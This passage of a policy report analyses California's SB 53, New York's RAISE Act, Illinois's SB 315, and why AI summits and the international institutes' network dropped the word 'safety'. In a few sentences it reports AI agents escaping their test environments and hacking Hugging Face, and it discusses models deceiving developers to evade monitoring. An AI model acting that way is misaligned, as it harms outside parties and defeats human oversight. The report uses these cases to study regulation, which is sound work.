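Supporters of SB 1047 considered it essential that developers be held to a standard they did not set themselves. The bill would have required a developer to take reasonable care, whatever its own policy said, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its weights, but sets no minimum for any of them. The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes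 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law is also weak on verification. Transformer described enforcement after the loss of the audits as more "trust" than "verify", since the state would depend on incident reports and whistleblowers. The final law protects fewer whistleblowers than the July version did. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full protocol on request, while SB 53 only requires developers to describe and justify what they removed and to keep the full text for five years.

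The narrower definition of an incident could matter most in practice. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone who fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The theft becomes reportable only once someone is hurt, which may be too late to prevent the harm. The definition leaves a similar gap for loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have been injured. Under SB 53, an escape that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The July version of the bill also covered loss of control that damaged property.

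Critics also thought the fines were too small. The newspaper calculated that $1 million for an event that killed 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. But the fine penalizes a company for failing to publish or report something, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. It is not compensation for deaths, and SB 53 does not stop victims from suing under ordinary negligence law. The criticism is fairer as a point about deterrence, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined.

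### The case that it made voluntary promises binding

Several leading developers had already published safety policies before SB 53, but a company that ignored its own policy mainly risked bad publicity. The attorney general can now seek a fine for each violation without showing that anyone was harmed. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed, because the August 2024 amendments had removed fines for harmless violations. A small fine the state can impose early may sometimes be more useful than a large one it can impose only after a disaster or a near miss.

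The published frameworks could also restore some of the liability that Wiener gave up. In a negligence case, a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, and Transformer pointed out that a public record of leading developers' promises would help judges and juries do this. A developer that took fewer precautions than all its competitors would then be in a weak position. This is a partial substitute at best, because it depends on someone suing after a harm has occurred.

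Woodside instead argued for disclosure as "evidence-generating policy". If nobody yet knows which harms will matter most, lawmakers can use incident reports and risk assessments to write better rules later. This argument meets Newsom's demand for evidence more directly than SB 1047 did. It is also a reason to dislike the final cuts, since audits and reports of stolen models would have produced more evidence.

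The value of the binding promises depends on whether companies keep making ambitious ones. A developer that can be fined for breaking a strict promise has a reason to make a vague one. Publicity gives it a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks. Bommasani and Singer's group expected a "race to the top" from disclosure combined with independent verification, but California enacted only disclosure. The law may therefore hold companies to their present standards without doing much to raise them.

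### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The following month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office enforces the law, told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office had already ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people without their consent, and was investigating the company. That case concerned harms that SB 53 does not cover, but it shows that the office was willing to confront one of the few companies large enough to fall under the law's main provisions.

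Evidence about incidents will take longer to become public, because the law exempts the reports from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incident reports, and the attorney general must summarize reports from whistleblowers. Both sets of summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public may learn how many serious incidents developers reported but not which models were involved.

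## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Two more states have enacted laws on frontier models since California's SB 53, and both copied much of its text. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul received a stricter bill and cut it back until it resembled California's law. In Illinois, legislators started from the same law and added the independent audits that Scott Wiener had dropped. Trade groups lobbied in both states, so the comparison helps show when organized opposition weakens a law.

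### The bill that New York's legislature passed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, lost several provisions before it reached a vote. When Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Fines could reach 5% of a developer's spending on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The version that passed on 12 June dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These caps were lower than the original ones only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on that computing power.

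The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to "heavy industry influence." That may be right, but the center also wrote that New York had first passed an audit requirement, and the June text contains none. This error makes its account too unreliable to establish who wanted the audits removed.

Even so, the June bill was much stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate text would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own. A developer would also have had to report stolen model weights, or a model that acted without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That autumn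 the San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood the industry's lobbying better than California's, though Hochul had not yet acted on it.

### What Hochul removed and what legislators won back

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to pass changes, called chapter amendments, afterwards. On 9 December 2025 Hochul sent back amendments that replaced the whole RAISE Act with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She negotiated and signed the bill on 19 December, although a source told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the message was "Take it or leave it". The table compares the June bill with her proposal and the agreed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

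| Subject | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Small models trained on a larger model's output | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
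| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline starts | On reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Once an incident has definitely occurred | On reasonable belief |
| Incidents that hurt nobody | Reportable if they show a higher risk | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

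City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislators with restoring the 72-hour deadline. The legislators also required developers to describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. Gounardes was proudest of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office, which has broader authority than California's agencies, registers large developers, charges them for its costs, and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

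In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and listed 72-hour reporting among the clarifications she had agreed on with the legislature (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). But the June bill already had that deadline, and her own proposal would have extended it to 15 days.

The June text defined an incident more broadly and would have taken effect in March 2026 if Hochul had signed it unchanged. OpenAI would then probably have had to report the escape of its agents, which hacked Hugging Face that summer, because they had acted in ways nobody requested and shown what such models could do. The agreed text does not take effect until January 2027 and, like SB 53, does not cover escapes that injure nobody.

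The revenue test can also miss an AI company that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it earns much. It may also exclude Chinese developers with low revenue. The June bill's rule on small models was meant for companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the output of larger ones. The political network Leading the Future had warned that the RAISE Act would help China win the AI race, but Hochul's rewrite removed the rule aimed at Chinese developers.

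### Who wanted California's text

Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had asked for major changes to the RAISE Act and suggested matching it more closely to SB 53. Hochul then proposed SB 53 almost word for word. The close match between the request and her proposal is stronger evidence of influence than a general rise in lobbying.

The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had also spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. The same week Hochul proposed her changes, Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Lapowsky noted that the primary was months away, so Leading the Future may have been trying to influence Hochul as well as voters. One of her sources had a "gut reaction" that the advertisements had scared the governor, but this is weak evidence, and Hochul's spokeswoman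 denied that donations affect government decisions.

Supporters of the bill had some access too. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) urged her to sign the bill as passed.

Hochul seems to have sought uniformity with California for its own sake, rather than simply doing what the industry told her. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. The group still welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

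The threat of federal preemption (federal law overriding state law) may have made California's text more attractive. President Trump announced that week that he would sign an order for "One Rulebook" on AI, and did so on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her proposal. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened their broadband funding. Some people had already suggested SB 53 as the basis of a national standard, so a copy of it might survive where a stricter law would not. But Hochul did not give this reason in the published part of her approval message, and she could have vetoed the bill if she had mainly feared federal action. She signed it eight days after the order. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* called it the first major state AI law to pass in the face of Trump's order.

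As in California, the sponsors accommodated a governor who could veto their bill. Hochul was probably accommodating the industry in turn, given the companies' request and her near-copy of SB 53, though she may also have thought that one standard was better policy.

### How the Illinois audits work

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as the other two laws and has New York's 72-hour deadline and fines. It is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

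From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take limited notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

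The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit largely checks whether a company did what it promised. If a developer promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scored above a certain level, an auditor would check whether the staff ran the test and respected the limit. The auditor would not have to judge whether the test was good or the limit too high. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the requirement "relatively modest" for this reason. It also warned that some companies' promises are too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

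The audits therefore address SB 53's weak verification but not its lack of a minimum standard. They might give a cautious legal department another reason to promise less. But a published audit that found nothing specific to check would embarrass the developer, and legislators could cite it to argue for minimum standards.

### Why the audits survived

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 and hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). Anthropic also supported a stricter bill by state Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits with child protection plans for chatbots. Moore does not report that OpenAI supported Didech's bill.

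TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the law or its audits. The other large developers' positions were less clear. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to a news story excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

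TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said more bluntly that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The criticism was fair, and the legislature responded by requiring competence and experience with frontier safety experts and by moving the start from 2027 to 2028. The audits' narrow scope also helps, since it is easier to check whether a company kept a promise than whether its model is safe.

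Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argued that audits would burden start-ups with few or no lawyers. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, but CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* also reports his reply that AI companies would grow so fast that this would soon be "not that much money". Even if he was right, a company with that revenue can afford an auditor. Kudon also complained that the audits broke a principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws, so he had evidently hoped that SB 53 would be the limit for the time being.

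In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), Didech justified keeping the audits by saying that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do them. California's bill had delayed audits until 2030 to give such firms time to grow. A year of growth may have helped, but it doesn't explain why California removed the audits instead of keeping the 2030 date.

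The Illinois senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house passed it 110 to 0, but a California committee had also approved audits without a dissenting vote, so support in the legislature does not explain the difference either. The two governors, however, behaved differently. Wiener was negotiating with a governor who had vetoed his previous bill, whereas Pritzker wrote on the evening of the house vote that he looked forward to signing. At the signing ceremony, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

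OpenAI's position had also changed. In 2025 it had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a European code or a federal agreement. In Illinois it endorsed a bill that included audits, saying that state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" while Congress failed to act. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the trade groups could hardly claim to represent the companies that would bear most of the cost.

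New evidence about the models may also have mattered. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public that spring. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators in 2025 had seen less alarming results. One state is not enough to establish which of these causes was decisive, but a willing governor and the split in the industry are the clearest differences from California.

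The opponents and the supportive companies still influenced the final law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a version of Didech's broader bill but switched to SB 315 because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. SB 315 kept the broader bill's audits but dropped its child protection plans.

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that went in the opposite direction, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published safety documents. The bill shows that disclosure can replace accountability as well as lead to it. It would also have accepted a European or federal commitment in place of the documents, much as OpenAI had proposed in California, though the similarity does not prove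 that OpenAI wrote the clause.

### A ceiling or a first step

Bores said after the signing in New York that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in industry had claimed it was. Six months earlier he had persuaded the legislature to pass a much stronger bill, so he had reason to present the compromise as progress. But one of Lapowsky's sources feared that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

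The history of the audit requirement supports Bores. Gounardes's March 2025 draft required developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", and SB 315 uses the same phrase, along with much of the draft's list of what an auditor must assess. New York dropped the clause that spring and California dropped its own version in September, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement the following year. Under SB 315, developers can follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule includes equivalent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the move to audits as a shift from transparency to verification.

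By mid-2026, opponents had failed to stop states from expanding disclosure requirements, but no state had restored the earlier bills' stronger rules on how developers must behave. Neither Illinois nor New York requires reasonable care or forbids the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Both copied California's revenue threshold and its narrow definition of an incident, which excludes model escapes that injure nobody.

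The similarity of the three state laws could keep their requirements modest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws have effectively created a national compliance standard. A fourth state can easily copy them, and companies that already comply have little reason to object, but any added requirement looks like a departure from the standard. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether the laws would be a "springboard" or would lock in modest rules as the long-term norm.

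Illinois is a poor test of Woodside's argument that disclosure produces evidence for better rules, because its legislators acted before any state had published a summary of incident reports. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Other disclosures may have helped a little, because Wisor relied on the companies' own safety evaluations. SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026.

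Events outside the legislatures could also explain why the later law was stronger. In September 2026, after several AI agents had escaped their test environments, Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Newsom had made a similar proposal, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Both governors had earlier insisted on weaker laws. The escapes probably influenced their change of tone more than any experience with disclosure did, because New York's law was not yet in force and California's was less than a year old.

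Congress could still impose a ceiling by overriding the state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would override many of their provisions. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". New York was preparing to enforce its law. The new office hired Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as its deputy director and first full-time employee in September, and the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Gilman's office will recommend changes to the law in its annual reports. It could also issue regulations asking developers for more information about near misses, some of which Hochul's rewrite had removed from the bill.

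## AI summits, the network of institutes and the countries that kept the word "safety"

The British and American institutes were part of a wider diplomatic effort that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. None of the three summits since has had "safety" in its title, and the institutes' international network dropped the word in December 2025. But most other national institutes have kept it, so the British and American changes were not simply part of a worldwide trend.

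### From Bletchley to Delhi

South Korea was the first host to leave "safety" out of the summit's name. It called its May 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusion as main themes, as Pouget (2024) noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. Sixteen companies still promised at the summit to identify, assess and manage AI risks, according to Rachovitsa, and governments issued the statement on "AI Safety Science" that led to the institutes' network.

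France changed the summit's programme as well as its title. At the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. Only the trust theme directly continued the work of Bletchley, and Britain and South Korea led its working group, Euronews (2025) reported. The two main initiatives France planned to announce were a foundation for public interest AI, with €2.5 billion over five years, and a coalition for sustainable AI.

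India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, held the next one in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

### Why France chose "Action"

France chose its title for the summit well before the American election. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, was already using it on 19 July 2024 in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), where she remarked that nobody yet knew who would win in November. The programme was also taking shape that summer, when working groups with more than 800 participants began meeting, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The Trump administration therefore cannot have caused the change. France may have been preparing for a Trump victory, but the reasons Bouverot gave had little to do with Washington.

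She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and that this discouraged people from taking the initiative. After two summits, the hosts also wanted to show that leaders were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted to discuss uses that ordinary people would notice, such as detecting cancer, and doubted that frontier models or red-teaming meant much to them. But she wanted governments to keep testing models, and to publish the results unless national security was at stake. She wanted no more voluntary commitments from companies and hoped technical standards would replace them.

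Bouverot had also co-chaired a government commission on AI, which delivered its report to Macron in March 2024. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype. It suggested that people were using these risks to justify barriers to entry that would benefit already dominant companies, most of them American. It also suspected the United States of trying to slow foreign developers with a rule that made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

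France also had its own AI developer, Mistral, to protect. Investors had valued the company at over $6 billion by February 2025 (Neuillé, *From Safety To Action*, 2025). During the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy had tried to loosen the rules, and Neuillé recalls the argument that the Act could be lethal for Mistral. Five days before the summit, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

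This is strong evidence that economic policy explains the French title. The organized opposition may also have contributed, because French officials who tried to weaken the AI Act were part of it. Like Marc Andreessen, they complained that safety rules protect large incumbents, but they were worried about American dominance, while he was defending American start-ups.

France also had a diplomatic motive. Pouget pointed out that many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its future risks, so a summit on openness and innovation could win France allies that the British and American emphasis on security would not. India may have chosen "Impact" because of the same concern, but this is an inference from its position as a developing country.

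### Vance's speech

The summit had dropped "safety" from its title months before Vice President JD Vance objected to the word in his speech there on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in The Spectator, he said his subject was AI opportunity rather than safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists Vance's four priorities: American AI should be the world's gold standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and workers should benefit from its growth. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. At the same summit, Macron argued for regulation, saying,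 "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Although Macron's government had dropped "safety" from the summit's title, he was, at least in public, more supportive of regulation than Vance, who complained about the word.

Parts of the organized opposition were delighted by Vance's speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the free-market think tank R Street praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation. Neither organization claimed to have asked for the speech, so their approval is only evidence that it suited them. R Street also gave Vance too much credit for changing the subject, since France had changed it at least seven months earlier.

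The speech may have mattered more as a signal. Governments that depended on American goodwill now knew that the administration disliked talk of AI safety, and they might drop the word "safety" to please Washington even if no American official asked them to.

### The declaration that Britain and the United States refused to sign

Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the summit's closing declaration, as did the EU and the African Union, but Britain and the United States did not. According to DW (2025), the declaration called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It therefore still mentioned safety, which France had dropped from the summit's title.

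The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Meyer mentioned two possible ones. The declaration referred to international frameworks and governance, which the administration associated with excessive regulation. It also promised inclusive AI and smaller digital divides, and many observers thought an administration opposed to diversity programmes would never sign that. Both explanations fit Vance's speech, but neither has much to do with catastrophic risk.

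The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". By this account, Britain refused to sign because the declaration was too weak on national security risks, whereas Vance thought governments already worried too much about danger. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy on those two subjects. In July a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the objections almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that any British AI law would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

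The security objection is plausible. Three days after the summit, Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at a security conference, and a government preparing that announcement would have noticed if the declaration said little about national security. But the objection is hardly a full explanation, because the declaration was not binding and Britain could have signed it and published its reservations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

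Britain also had reasons to avoid annoying Trump. He had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exporters, and the BBC reported that the government was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners". The ministers' objection may have been both sincere and convenient. No American official is known to have asked them to refuse.

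### The network and its joint tests

The institutes' network was more technical than the summits. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some members had no safety institute, so in its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as institutes and "government mandated offices". The US institute was the first chair. NIST listed four areas of cooperation: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of more countries.

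Members tested models together three times in nine months. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first test, a proof of concept. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers the second, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers the third.

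| Date | Subject | Leaders | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trial run on a single model | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyber-attacks | Britain, Singapore, Japan | Not listed |

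The American absence began before the US institute was renamed. In February 2025 the institute's director left and most of its staff faced dismissal, so it may have been unable to take part in the second test. That explanation is less convincing for the third test, because the threat to the staff had passed by March. Rachovitsa concluded that the United States had distanced itself from the network's activities. It remained a member, however, and the Australian Department of Industry lists it among the members that met in Vancouver in July 2025.

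### How the network lost the word

Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, described the dispute over the network's name in several interviews with MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Two days after Lutnick renamed the US institute, Kim said the change would not affect the network much. He thought it showed that the Trump administration wanted to keep or strengthen American dominance (Yoo, 2025, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*).

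In Vancouver the following month, members discussed a proposal to rename the network as well. They did not approve it because some of them opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Rachovitsa writes that the United States and Britain proposed the change. She quotes Kim, who responded to the political tension by saying that the institutes were doing science and that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

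Within five months the members had changed their minds. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, they renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex first reported the change (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). The British government confirmed it the next day, 9 December, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. It did not say in its press release who had asked for the new name, but Kim confirmed an MLex report that the change followed "UK-led calls" (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Britain therefore seems to have led the December change. The evidence of US involvement is weaker and concerns the earlier attempt.

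The official explanations were vague. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Kim likewise said it would bring the network's priorities into line with a year of rapid change. Neither cited a test result or event that had made "safety" the wrong word.

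Kim had been more specific in October, when he told MLex that the institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by the models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The obvious name to match that shift was "security", but the members did not adopt it.

"Measurement" and "evaluation" look more like a compromise. They describe what the members do together, whether their institutes are named after safety, security or standards. Countries that had resisted the change in July did not have to accept Britain's preferred word, and the American centre could take part without using a term its government disliked. The change may also have been practical, because two of the largest members no longer called themselves safety institutes. But the members had chosen the old name in 2024 even though it had never fitted all of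 them.

The reluctant members can reasonably be described as accommodating other governments. No company or campaign group is known to have asked for the change. Any influence the organized opposition had here was indirect, through its allies in the American government.

The network's older work now appears under the new name too. The third test's report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), has a cover dated July 2025, but a copy posted in January 2026 has the new name on that cover. The Australian government also uses the new name on its pages about the second and third tests, both updated in June 2026. A reader of these documents might not realize that the network ever had "safety" in its name.

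### The network's work in 2026

Since the renaming, the network has published guidance instead of new joint tests. In February 2026 its members announced that they agreed on several principles for evaluations, including transparency and reproducibility (others can repeat a test and get the same result). MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that they planned to discuss open questions at the Delhi summit the following week.

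In July they met in Seoul, where they completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, and keep results comparable when different people run the same test. It also explains how to find out the most a model can do, since a badly designed test can make a capable model look weak. The guide builds on a NIST publication, so American methods still influence the network even though the United States missed two of the network's three tests.

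UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes the Seoul meeting, does not mention a fourth joint test. The new name probably did not cause the gap in joint testing, which had already lasted almost five months when the members adopted it. They may have decided that they had learned enough from three exercises to write the guide. Their next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents, the subject of the third test.

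### Institutes that kept or adopted "safety"

At the beginning of 2025, six of the network's members had an institute with "safety" in its name: Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only Britain and the United States have since dropped the word.

South Korea created its institute as a result of the Seoul summit. The Korea Times (2025) said the institute would lead the country's research on AI risks, "such as abuse and loss of control". On its website, the institute compares itself to a sherpa who deals with dangers in advance so that people can rely on AI with confidence (Korea AISI, *AISI Leadership*). It expected its funding to increase sharply in 2026. In December 2025, when the network was dropping the word "safety", Kim said that his staff were preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". In 2026 he announced a Korean edition of the *International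 AI Safety Report*, according to KDI, a Korean research institute.

But Kim, whose field is information security, also described the institutes' shift towards malicious use. The Korean institute may therefore have moved towards security while keeping its name, whereas the UK institute changed its name and kept working on loss of control. Kim was talking about institutes in general, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a budget or a list of projects. Still, a country that keeps the word "safety" has not necessarily kept the priorities that went with it in 2023.

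The Canadian and Singaporean institutes both published papers for the network in 2026 under their existing names, in a series that also included a French paper. It would be hard to tell from the papers' subjects which of these bodies had "safety" in their names. The Canadians argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The Singaporeans discussed how to test a complete AI system as people use it, rather than only the model. The French paper advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking which decision a test would inform.

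Japan's institute, which helped to lead the second and third tests, also kept its name. Japan AISI published the reports of both.

Australia adopted the word "safety" after Britain and the United States had dropped it. It had joined the network without an institute of its own, and its industry department described the Vancouver meeting as a way to advance "AI safety science". In November 2025 the Australian government said it would set up an AI Safety Institute, about two weeks before the network announced its new name.

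India is not a member of the network, but Rachovitsa counts it among the countries that have set up safety institutes. India used "safety" for its institute and "Impact" for its summit, which suggests that it chose the summit's title to suit the guests, not because it rejected the word "safety".

France is harder to classify because the French word *sécurité*, like the Chinese *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. Neuillé reported that France announced INESIA, its equivalent of a safety institute, on 3 February 2025, eleven days before the British renaming. The UK institute translates INESIA's full name as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but the French name is poor evidence that France preferred either meaning.

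### How far the change spread

The number of network members that use "safety" in the name of their own institute fell only from six to five, counting Australia's. The decline is much clearer in the names that governments share. A summit host wants a theme that will attract as many leaders as possible, and an international network needs a name that all its members can accept, so a single objection matters more than it does when a government names its own office.

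Closeness to Washington is not a good explanation either. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are all military allies of the United States, but only Britain renamed its institute, and the other four signed the Paris declaration. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence, so they had at least as much reason as Britain to please Trump. Britain was perhaps politically closer to him in early 2025 than, for example, Canada, which was in an open dispute with him over tariffs. But defining closeness so narrowly that only Britain qualifies would make the explanation circular.

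Seth and Sankarapu were mostly right that the summit titles and the renamings of the British and American institutes had independent causes. France chose "Action" for economic and diplomatic reasons that predate Trump's election, and the two institutes later dropped "safety" from their names under different domestic pressures.

Seth and Sankarapu did not discuss the network, where the causes of the name changes were clearly connected. Its members considered a new name only after the British and American institutes had changed theirs, and Britain then led the calls for it. Changes that began separately can reinforce each other in this way once governments share an organization. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea agreed to drop "safety" from the network's name but kept it in the names of their own institutes.

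## Choices by private bodies: Anthropic's pause commitment and Open Philanthropy's new name

Anthropic is a company and Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, so no minister could order them to change, and anything they changed to placate opponents would be their own choice. Governments can still put heavy pressure on such bodies. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the White House reportedly removed the new director of the US testing centre because he had worked at Anthropic. But a private body can refuse a demand and accept the penalty, which a unit of a government department can seldom do.

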